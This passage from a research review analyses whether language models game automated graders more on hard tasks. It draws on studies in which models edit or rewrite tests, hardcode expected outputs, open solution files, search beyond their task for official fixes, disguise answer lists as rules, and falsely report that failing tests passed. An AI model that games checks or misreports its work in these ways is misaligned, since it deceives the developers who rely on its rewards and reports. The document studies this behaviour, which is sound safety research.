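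Egashira and colleagues' results with unreliable triggers also fit the formula. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and their accuracy ended close to that of normal training. A trigger with h = 0.5 earned more reward than honest work at the start, when accuracy was about 20%, but less once accuracy passed 50%. The models apparently got better at honest work before they learned to rely on the trigger. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell towards zero, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result for the half-reliable trigger to the weak association between its use and correct answers. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

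The formula predicts more gaming on hard tasks only if h falls more slowly than p. A trick that works 95% of the time (h = 0.95) on an easy task with p = 0.9 is worth 0.05. If both h and p are 0.1 on a hard task, it is worth nothing. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat when their rate of honest success levelled off or fell, which fits the formula. But the same models cheated less on hard programming problems than on easier ones, which the paper attributes to cheating also being harder to carry out on difficult problems. A fixed trigger phrase should have the same h at every difficulty, but a trick that requires understanding the problem probably won't.

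### What false negatives add

Most of the errors shown to increase with difficulty are false negatives. Zhou and colleagues found this in the judges they tested, and strict tests in SWE-Gym also produce false negatives. By themselves, these errors give a model an incentive to game the grader only if the model can predict what the grader will accept.

False negatives also make other loopholes more valuable, because they reduce the reward for honest work. The gain from gaming depends on the measured pass rate q, which includes the grader's errors, not the true pass rate p:

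h − q

Suppose a model solves a hard task 40% of the time, and the judge rejects 49% of correct answers but never accepts an honest mistake. Honest work then earns the reward only about 20% of the time, so the advantage of a trick that always earns it rises from 60 to about 80 percentage points. Unpredictable rejections can therefore strengthen the incentive to game the judge even if the model cannot exploit them. Random false positives weaken that incentive, because they also reward honest failures.

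Some false negatives may be predictable. If a judge solves a problem incorrectly and grades responses against its own solution, it acts like a faulty answer key, rejecting the correct answer and accepting responses that make the same mistake. A model trained on the same data as the judge might be able to predict which mistakes the judge tends to make.

Majority-vote labels also become less reliable on hard questions, and they are easy to predict because the label is the model's own most common answer. If the model thinks that answer is right, it will submit it honestly. The motives diverge when the model suspects that most of its attempts share a mistake, because it can then earn the reward by repeating the mistake and will lose it by correcting the mistake.

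## Whether models game the grader more on hard tasks

Gaming can affect training only if it occurs in some attempts. If a trick works equally well at every difficulty, the gain from using it, h − p, is larger on hard tasks, but a model may not respond to that difference. It might not find the trick, might avoid it, or might use it equally often on every task.

Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which researchers test a finished model without training it further. An evaluation can show that a model has learned a habit, but not which training tasks it learned the habit from.

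### Easier and harder versions of the same task

One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the difficulty of three games while keeping the opportunities to cheat the same. Each game had an exploitable bug in its rules and came with a file containing the solution. Five models played ten games at each of five difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, Wordle went from six guesses to two. The Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, went from three disks to seven. A sliding-tile puzzle went from a starting shuffle of 5 random moves to one of 50.

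For most combinations of model and game, cheating became more common with each step in difficulty. The size of the rise is uncertain because each setting had ten games, so a single game changes the rate by ten percentage points.

Some of the harder games also last longer. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so the harder version gives a model more turns to come across a way to cheat. Wordle gets shorter as it gets harder, so extra turns can't explain a rise in cheating there. Opening the solution file also counted as cheating, although the instructions gave models access to the files and did not forbid reading them. Some models may have opened it out of curiosity, but it isn't obvious why they would be more curious in harder games.

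*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on more realistic work, such as searching server logs for the cause of a fault. Each task had a standard variant and a hard one with two to ten times as much data, misleading extra files and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants and 12 on the standard ones. Both variants offered the same ways to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more on the hard ones. The table shows five of the models, with their success rates on the standard tasks.

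| Model | Success rate | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The samples were small, and the individual increases for models that started near zero are not statistically significant. The evidence is that the increase appears across models. The hard variants also changed several things at once, so time pressure or the extra files could have caused the increase, rather than the difficulty of doing the task honestly.

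Cheating rates differed more between models than between task variants. On standard tasks, o3 cheated almost three times as often as GPT-4o did on hard ones, even though o3 solved more of the tasks. How close a task is to the edge of a model's ability therefore cannot explain most of the variation between models. Training is a more likely explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero, whose further training relied on reinforcement learning, cheated far more.

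Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step used the results of earlier ones. Cheating rose sharply when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first graded on hidden data, so the model could no longer check its own work. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from the model being unable to check whether an honest answer is good enough.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles that a model can game in the same way at every level of difficulty. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The grader checks only whether the answer sorts those particular trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked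 the answer again, because only a real rule still works with the new names.

Across all the models, Helff and colleagues found 40 lists in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the incentive, since the trick always passes while honest attempts succeed less often on harder levels. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the paper classes as not trained by reinforcement learning against automatic graders, never submitted a list.

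A model might also resort to a list after looking for the rule and failing to find it. That explanation is less convincing for some of GPT-5's answers, which disguised the list as a rule. GPT-5-mini also produced more lists when it reasoned more, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Extra reasoning should help a model solve more puzzles and so leave it less reason to cheat, but here it apparently also helped the model find the loophole. The study covers only one kind of puzzle, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

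### Searching for answers that are not there

Researchers usually set difficulty levels without reference to any one model. The variance of a model's rewards on a task suits the clustering argument better, because it is low both when the model always succeeds and when it always fails. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used this measure to choose 20 tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Eight models attempted each task three times, and a ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline.

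Gui had removed all later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so a model could not find the official fix. Nearly all the models searched for it anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some looked through the project's history, and others searched the rest of the computer.

The searches were more common on tasks with higher variance. Seven of the eight models searched on a task whose rewards had a standard deviation of 1.03, but only two did on a task with a standard deviation of 0.70. None searched on two tasks that were among the lowest. (A reward of 0 or 1 could not produce a standard deviation as high as 1.03, so these rewards must have used a wider scale.)

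A task that a model never solves has no variance, so although Gui describes the high-variance tasks as the hardest, the result is better read as a sign that gaming is more common near the edge of ability. This reading is tentative because Gui gives one figure per task rather than per model, and a task at the edge for one of the eight models may be routine for another. Gui also picked every task to be challenging, which leaves few easy ones for comparison.

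These are counts of attempts, none of which could have earned a reward. Some may have been ordinary engineering. For example, every model, including the baseline, inspected the installed software on a task about a faulty build system. That was the baseline's only flagged action in the study, so difficult tasks do not lead every model to search for the answer.

Gui's explanation is that the other models learned to search during reinforcement learning, in environments that contained the answers. This would explain why they kept searching when there was nothing to find, but confirming it would require access to those environments.

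### When a task is going badly

The same task can go very differently for two models. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal that a task is going badly for the model working on it. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. For each model, they calculated the average difference between the two kinds of story in the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. This difference gave them a direction along which to measure activations in other situations.

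The signal worked as intended in a simple test. It rose with the number of failed attempts reported in a message, levelling off at around ten, but showed no comparable rise when the running time given in the same message was longer.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task whose tests contradicted each other, so it could pass only by cheating. They compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. The change was more informative than the level, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model began cheating in other runs.

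Of the other two models, Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller version of the same rise on this benchmark. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was higher in cheating runs than in successful ones, but it was just as high in runs where the model failed without cheating.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed the signal directly. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without intervention and in 39% when they reduced the signal moderately. The model still identified the tests as contradictory, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. A reduction twice as large stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed. These results are good evidence that the signal can influence cheating, but the interventions were about ten times as large as the signal's natural rise, so the signal probably accounts for only part of the cheating in ordinary runs.

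Tasks with contradictory tests are beyond the edge of ability, because no honest attempt can pass. The researchers also used problems with honest solutions, and Qwen's signal again rose before it cheated, but it cheated in only five runs.

If repeated failure encourages gaming, a task's difficulty should matter mainly because it affects how often a particular model fails. Describing high stakes seems to have less effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference to how often they cheated. Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less when the stakes were higher.

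### Gaming during training

Experiments that follow a model through training have mostly varied the loophole or the reward available for honest work, not the difficulty of each task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answers. In one set of runs, they replaced the leaked answer with a calculation of up to three steps, so that "12" might become "3 × 3 + 3". Longer calculations delayed the gaming, but every version ended with a reward close to 1.

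The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that a model games the grader when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. The support is partial because they never tested a loophole that was harder than solving the problem honestly, since a three-step sum is still much easier than most competition problems. They also kept the problems the same, so we can't tell from these runs whether harder problems would have led to more gaming.

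In another run, the model learned to use hints even though only the olympiad problems, about a quarter of the training data, contained them. A loophole in one difficult part of the training data can therefore be enough for a model to learn to game the grader. The easier problems had no hints, so this run does not show that the model prefers gaming on hard problems.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model on their puzzles about trains, one with the original grader and one with a grader that renamed the trains before checking the answer. With the original grader, more answers passed than contained a real rule from partway through training, and the gap kept widening. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. This is clear evidence that the weak grader caused the behaviour, although the comparison averages over difficulty levels.

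*From Rebound to Remedy* found that its models cheated sooner when honest reward was scarce, and that their cheating changed during training. In roughly the first ten steps, the models' rewritten tests still contained checks that their own programs failed. When the models returned to cheating after about step 25, their new tests checked nothing. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeated runs.

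These results show that a model can start gaming the grader when honest work earns too little reward across its whole training set, but not that it then games mainly the problems it cannot solve. Gaming could start because of hard problems and spread to easy ones, especially when the same trick works on all of them. This may have happened in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, where the model tampered with its tests at every level of difficulty.

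If models game the grader more on hard tasks, the difference would have to appear while they are still learning to game it. Once a model games nearly every task, its rates of gaming on easy and hard tasks can barely differ.

### Comparisons between benchmarks

The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Countdown-Code*, which trained models on a number game where they could also edit the tests. It then tried three of them on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode set. The models saw up to three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed these visible tests did so by cheating, and the table shows the share it flagged.

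| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

Successful cheating made up a smaller share of passing solutions on harder problems. Honest solutions should pass less often on those problems, so the share would have risen if successful cheating had remained equally common. The drop suggests that successful cheating declined more steeply than other ways of passing. In terms of the incentive, h may have fallen faster than p.

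The figures leave out failed attempts to cheat, so the models may have tried just as often on LeetCode as on the other benchmark. The paper's explanation is that cheating also gets harder on harder tasks, but it did not test this. Some of the cheating consisted of returning the expected outputs of the visible tests, which takes little understanding of the problem. The two benchmarks may also differ in other ways, such as the form of their tests.

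The same paper contains a small piece of evidence for the opposite pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote example solutions to the number game for the paper, occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct answer. About 1.2% of the examples that passed the tests involved cheating.

An older comparison between benchmarks seems to show much more gaming on hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI models work without supervision, tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that o3 gamed the grader in 0.7% of its runs on the first set, HCAST. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on the harder set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%.

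Difficulty is only one of METR's explanations. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The software through which the model acted also differed, as did METR's detection methods. For RE-Bench, METR staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming among the high scores, while for HCAST they reviewed runs that another model had flagged as suspicious. Because of these differences, comparing the two benchmarks gives little information about the effect of difficulty.

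### Measuring gaming by pass rate

None of these studies measures how the rate at which a model games each training task varies with its pass rate on that task. The evaluations vary difficulty but do not train the model, and the training experiments report gaming only for whole sets of tasks.

This is hard to measure because gaming changes the pass rate. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task succeed 10% of the time, and it games the grader in 60% of its attempts with a trick that always works. The measured pass rate is then 64%, so the task looks fairly easy. The true pass rate is only 4%, which makes the task look harder than it is, because most attempts never try to solve the problem.

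Counting only the honest attempts would give the right figure of 10% if the model chose at random when to game the grader. But if it games mainly when it is stuck, as Gui observed, the remaining honest attempts will be the ones that were going well, and the estimate will be too high.

A copy of the model trained without access to the loophole would give a cleaner estimate. *From Rebound to Remedy* already includes such copies, trained on the same problems but unable to edit the tests. Researchers could compare how often the model with the loophole games each problem with how often the copy without it solves that problem at the same stage of training. If gaming depends on the edge of the model's own ability, it should become less common on problems that the copy learns to solve. If it depends on absolute difficulty, it should stay concentrated on the same problems even as the copy improves.

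## Whether divergent episodes cluster or grow smoothly with the capability gap

Divergent episodes can both cluster and grow smoothly with the capability gap. If graders err more on hard tasks, divergence is concentrated at the edge of the model's ability at any point in training, and it also rises smoothly as training moves that edge towards harder tasks. The clustering and smooth-growth explanations differ on what causes the rise, and so on whether a developer could reduce it by changing only the tasks.

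### What each picture predicts

The clustered picture ties unreliable rewards to the difficulty of the task, and the smooth picture ties them to the capability gap.

| | Clustered | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks diverge for a given model? | Mostly hard ones | Easy and hard ones about equally |
| What happens as the model improves? | Divergence rises as the edge moves to harder tasks, but old tasks stay as they were | Divergence rises on every task, including old ones |
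| What happens if the tasks get easier while the model and grader stay the same? | Divergence falls at once | Divergence stays the same |

A developer who looked only at tasks near the edge of the model's ability would see divergence rise whether divergent episodes cluster or grow smoothly with the capability gap. To tell which is happening, the developer would also have to check easier tasks, or vary task difficulty while keeping the model fixed.

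### An illustrative model

A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows how the pictures fit together. It places the difficulty of a task (d), the ability of the model (a) and the competence of the grader (c) on a single scale. The grader's error rate is half a logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

E(d) = 0.5 / (1 + exp(c − d))

Suppose a grader has a competence of 2, and training centres on tasks whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The grader's error rate is close to zero on very easy tasks, 25% when difficulty equals its competence, and close to 50%, or chance, on very hard tasks. For simplicity, assume that every error makes an episode divergent, although many real errors would not.

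The table compares this rule with two others. One replaces d with a, so errors depend on the capability gap and not on the task. The other fixes the error rate at 25%.

| What errors depend on | Tasks | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | At the edge | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| Difficulty | Two units easier | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| Capability gap | At the edge | 6% | 25% | 44% |
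| Capability gap | Two units easier | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| Neither | Any | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When grading errors depend on difficulty, divergence is more common at the edge than on easier tasks at every level of ability, and it grows smoothly with the capability gap. At the edge, task difficulty d equals the model's ability a, so the error rate is 0.5 / (1 + exp(c − a)), which depends only on the difference between a and the grader's competence c. When errors depend on neither difficulty nor the gap, divergence does not cluster at the edge or grow with the gap.

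Changing the tasks can distinguish the first two rules. At ability 2, switching to tasks two units easier cuts the error rate from 25% to 6% if errors depend on difficulty, but leaves it at 25% if they depend on the gap. However, if pass rates follow the S-shaped curve that Washbourne and colleagues assumed for ZAYA1-8B, with a spread of one unit, the model solves the easier tasks 88% of the time, and only 64% of groups of eight would carry a gradient, compared with 99% at the edge.

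If the grader's competence rises as fast as the model's ability, the error rate at the edge stays constant, but errors remain about four times as common there as on tasks two units easier. Divergent episodes then cluster at the edge without becoming more common as the model improves. If the grader falls far behind, the clustering fades because grading becomes unreliable on the easier tasks too. At ability 6, the error rates are 49% at the edge and 44% on the easier tasks.

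The smoothness comes from the shape of the curve. If the grader's curve were three times as steep, the error rate at the edge would go from 0.1% to 25% to almost 50% as ability rose from 0 to 2 to 4. A developer who tested the grader at ability 0 would have little warning of this increase.

### Evidence about where errors fall

The clearest evidence that divergent episodes cluster comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that judges without an answer key reject far more correct answers on hard problems. But a model often cannot predict these rejections, so they encourage gaming mainly by reducing the reward for honest work. The study's hardest problems also may not be at the edge of any one model's ability.

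The false positives in the same study fit smooth growth better, since they depended more on the strength of the model being judged than on the difficulty of the problem. One judge accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions and 83% of a stronger model's. False positives matter more for a model's motives, because they are the errors it can most directly turn into reward. However, these solutions contained honest mistakes, and a judge may not be equally lenient towards deliberate tricks.

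A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes for the judge to miss, which would normally offset some of the increase. Training at the edge removes that offset because it keeps giving the model tasks it often fails. If both models were wrong half the time, false positives would make up 16% of the weak model's attempts and just over 40% of the stronger model's. Selecting tasks at the edge can therefore make the smooth rise steeper, even when the judge is equally lenient on easy and hard tasks.

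Test suites come closer to the rule in which errors depend on neither. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, among tasks the model sometimes solved, flawed ones were about as likely as the others to contribute to the gradient. The share of passing attempts that were wrong showed no clear peak at intermediate pass rates. One likely reason is that a missing requirement makes a test unfair whether the programming is easy or hard. The audit is good evidence against strong clustering for tests of this kind, but it followed one model on one collection of tasks, so it provides little evidence about how the share of wrong passes would change as models improve.

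Errors can also cluster by environment, the set of tasks, tools and tests that a developer builds together. The leaky Python problems that Zhang studied had weak tests, and difficulty explained little about where false rewards appeared. Some models apparently learn to recognise environments that are easy to exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that its model Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easier and harder to exploit, and that the difference grows during training.

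That growth would increase divergence even if the grader's errors never changed, because a more capable model can predict and recognise more of them.

The pattern of errors differs among these graders. Judges' false rejections depend on task difficulty, their false acceptances depend on the strength of the model, and flaws in test suites depend mostly on who wrote the tests. Most comparisons find more gaming on harder versions of the same task, but this could be because gaming gains more on hard tasks, so it does not by itself show where graders make errors.

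### How reward selects motives

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, describes how divergent episodes might change an AI model's motives. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's thinking that influence its actions, such as motives and habits. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To predict what will drive a model's behavior after training, one asks which patterns training would have reinforced most.

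The training-gamers described earlier could do well in this selection, whether they want reward or influence for its own sake or as a means to something else. Kludges could too. These are collections of narrower goals and habits that happened to score well, such as copying expected test results into a program or flattering the user. The aligned motive scores lower than these patterns only in divergent episodes.

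A simple calculation shows how much the divergent episodes matter. Suppose training-gaming guides a share m of the model's attempts and the aligned motive guides the rest. Let D be the share of episodes that diverge, and G the average extra reward that gaming earns in them. If each update changes the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its advantage, with a small step size η, then

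change in m ≈ η × m(1 − m) × D × G

Episodes in which both motives lead to the same output contribute nothing, however many there are. If gaming never occurs, m is zero and cannot grow. Otherwise, halving D doubles the number of updates gaming needs to reach a given share, but does not stop its growth. Stopping it would require a counteracting effect, such as tricks failing on tasks where honest work would have passed. Those failures reduce G and can make it negative.

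Clustering matters in this calculation because the average gain from a divergent episode is different at the edge than across all tasks. If it were the same, a hundred divergent episodes at the edge would have the same effect as a hundred spread across all tasks. The next table again uses the illustrative model at ability 2, under the assumption that each grading error allows a trick that always works. The gain is then one minus the honest pass rate.

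| Tasks | Honest pass rate | Gain where a trick exists | Average gain if errors follow difficulty | Average gain if errors are 25% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units easier | 88% | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| At the edge | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Two units harder | 12% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

If grading errors become more common as tasks get harder, an average episode at the edge favours gaming about 18 times as strongly as one on the easier tasks. If the error rate is constant, the ratio is still about four. The pressure on motives can therefore cluster on hard tasks even when the errors do not. This pressure keeps rising beyond the edge, so in this example it would peak at the edge only if training left out harder tasks.

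The formula for m is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. One experiment used GRPO to train a policy consisting of a table of probabilities for 16 actions in response to each of 512 prompts. Rewards depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that the reward function ignored. This trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative.

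This suggests another way for training-gaming to spread. A model that thinks about what the tests probably check might write better honest programs, since tests usually check what the designers want. Thinking about the grader would then earn more reward on average, even without divergent episodes. The argument that only divergence separates the motives holds only if both motives lead to equally good ordinary work.

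The behavioral selection model also leaves out two processes that could change an AI's motives in ways that the rewards do not predict. A capable AI may reflect on its goals and revise them, and copies of a deployed AI may influence one another through shared memory.

### Whether training makes models follow the grader

In the promise-breaking experiment described earlier, a late checkpoint of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely than an early one did. The same study tested this more broadly, using programming style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of four checkpoints on synthetic documents in which the grader favoured one style and either the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law favoured the opposite. They trained further copies on documents that left out the grader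 and described a conflict between two of the other authorities.

If a model learns only that graders like single quotation marks, it may infer that users like them too and use them to please the users. Documents that give the grader and the users opposing preferences rule out this innocent explanation. The researchers also tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, it identified the right authority each time. On three other evaluations, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that model had learned its role less well.

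Across 14 coding evaluations of the o3 checkpoints, the tendency to side with the grader increased on average from early to late in training, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the training run made the model more responsive to its grader in particular. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker on a set of longer programming exercises, where results for some pairs of authorities were uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers could not explain the difference, although the models may have recalled the documents less often in some settings.

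A separate test compared ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, documents about the grader shifted one style choice by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training a model to exploit graders can therefore make it more responsive to a grader's supposed preferences on matters unrelated to cheating.

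Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. The two training runs differed in many ways, so comparing them does not show which features of training matter.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Attention to the grader was apparently earning reward, as the selection account requires. But the extra reward may not have come from gaming, since attention to the grader could also help with honest work, and the intervention might have impaired the model in other ways.

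None of these experiments traces the change to particular training episodes. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Sorting those episodes by pass rate would show whether this awareness is concentrated at the edge of the model's ability.

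### Whether clustered episodes teach only a narrow habit

A sceptic might accept that divergence clusters but doubt that it changes a model's motives. If the divergent episodes are confined to one part of the training set, the model may learn a habit that suits only that part. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests, without ever reasoning about how it will earn reward.

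The strength of this reply depends on what the clustered episodes have in common. Suppose training contains 1,000 divergent episodes, spread evenly over ten environments that each have a different loophole. A habit that exploits one loophole is reinforced in 100 episodes, while a general disposition to work out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. If every episode came from the same environment, training would reinforce the habit and the disposition equally, and the model would probably learn the habit because it is simpler.

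Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more formal treatment of such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models, and the results support it as a way to account for changes in traits. Developers could use it to compare the pressure towards a narrow habit with the pressure towards a general disposition.

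*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. When initial probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold reduction in its initial probability requires multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor.

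Tasks at the edge of a model's ability have similar pass rates but can come from very different environments. ZAYA1-8B, for example, trained near the edge of its ability in 400 environments. Divergent episodes in such a programme could cluster by difficulty and still vary in other respects. The edge also moves as the model improves, so a trick that works on one problem stops earning extra reward once the model masters that problem, while a general disposition to please the grader can still earn extra reward on the next. Clustering at a moving edge should therefore favour general strategies more than clustering in one badly built environment does.

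Training could also favour the rule of working honestly and looking for a trick when stuck, which is broader than a narrow habit but narrower than a general motive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current models seem particularly likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they cannot succeed without cheating or lying. A model with this rule would behave that way, but so would a thorough training-gamer, because honest work is usually the best way to score well on an easy task.

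The experiments on programming style help separate the two possibilities. A model does not have to be stuck to choose between single and double quotation marks, yet on short Python problems the later checkpoints of o3 still leaned more towards what they believed the grader wanted. A rule that applies only after failure would not produce that result.

Anthropic tested more directly how far gaming spreads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on many kinds of graded task. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things when they told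 it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

The result counts against the simplest form of the reply, since the model learned much more than a few separate tricks. However, the behaviour depended on signs of grading, as one would expect from a motive aimed at the grader, which gives the model nothing to pursue when no grader seems to be present. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of divergent episodes, because its training environments were chosen to be bad, whereas the clustering argument concerns fewer such episodes in otherwise sound training.

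A study by OpenAI suggests that a small amount of training data can change a model's behaviour broadly, at least for good traits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the researchers mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and of gaming the grader, so data from one subject can affect behaviour in others. But the researchers designed those conversations to teach general traits, whereas grading errors arise by accident and may reward conflicting behaviours.

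The number of episodes needed may also fall once a model has begun trying to score well with its grader. Redwood Research expects such models to respond to new incentives after very little training, because they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward. A model like this could learn from a few episodes at the edge of its ability that a certain kind of grader is easy to fool, and use this wherever it expects that kind of grader, whereas a narrow habit has to be learned again for each new loophole.

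## Filtering and selection practices that change the result

The way developers prepare training tasks affects how many grading errors reach a model. They can drop suspect tasks, repair the grader, generate tasks whose answers a program can check, or train on easier material. Each practice removes only some of the errors, and several also discard sound tasks.

### Dropping tasks the model never solves

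The cheapest filter drops every task that the model fails in all its trial attempts. In SWE-Gym, this removes many flawed tasks but few of the ones that affect the gradient. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the filter still helps by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set:

- The original set kept SWE-Gym's own descriptions and tests.
- The filtered set replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved.
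- The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, 42 of them with repaired descriptions. It had the same mix of difficulty as the original set, including 77 never-solved tasks.
- The hardened set was the audited set with extra tests to catch false positives.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved new tasks from two benchmarks. The last column averages the gain over the untrained model.

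| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Hardened | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Each of the three audited runs gained more, averaged over both benchmarks, than any of the original runs. If the two sets were equally good, that would happen one time in 20, so the evidence is fairly strong for such a small experiment. The result for the filter is less certain, because without its worst run the filtered set would have gained 2.3 points on average, more than the original set.

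The filtered set had the highest training reward and the largest share of groups that carried a gradient, at 70.8% compared with 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original. Neither measure predicted performance on new tasks, because both depend on the tests that the audit found faulty.

Two differences could explain the audit's advantage, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. About a fifth of the gradient-carrying groups in the original and filtered sets came from flawed tasks. The audited set also kept hard tasks that the model could learn to solve. Its 77 never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set.

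The audited runs' advantage appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the original runs peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited runs ended at 53.0%. This fits Washbourne and colleagues' view that grading errors matter more as a model runs out of things to learn from the sound tasks, although other kinds of overtraining could cause the same decline.

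Auditing cost at least $1.30 per task in language-model fees, or about $2,900 for the 2,265 tasks examined. It also shrank the collection to 1,087 tasks, because only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. The audit targeted tests that reject correct work, so most of the overly lenient tests remained.

### Using a stronger model to separate hard tasks from broken ones

A task that a weak model never solves may be broken or merely hard, and further attempts with a larger budget help to tell which. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 16 such attempts at the tasks it had never solved in eight attempts. Of the tasks it still never solved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

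*Magistral* (2025), which describes the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, uses a stronger model for the same purpose. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and reduced them to 501,000 by removing incomplete problems and those whose answers were hard to check. It then filtered them in two stages:

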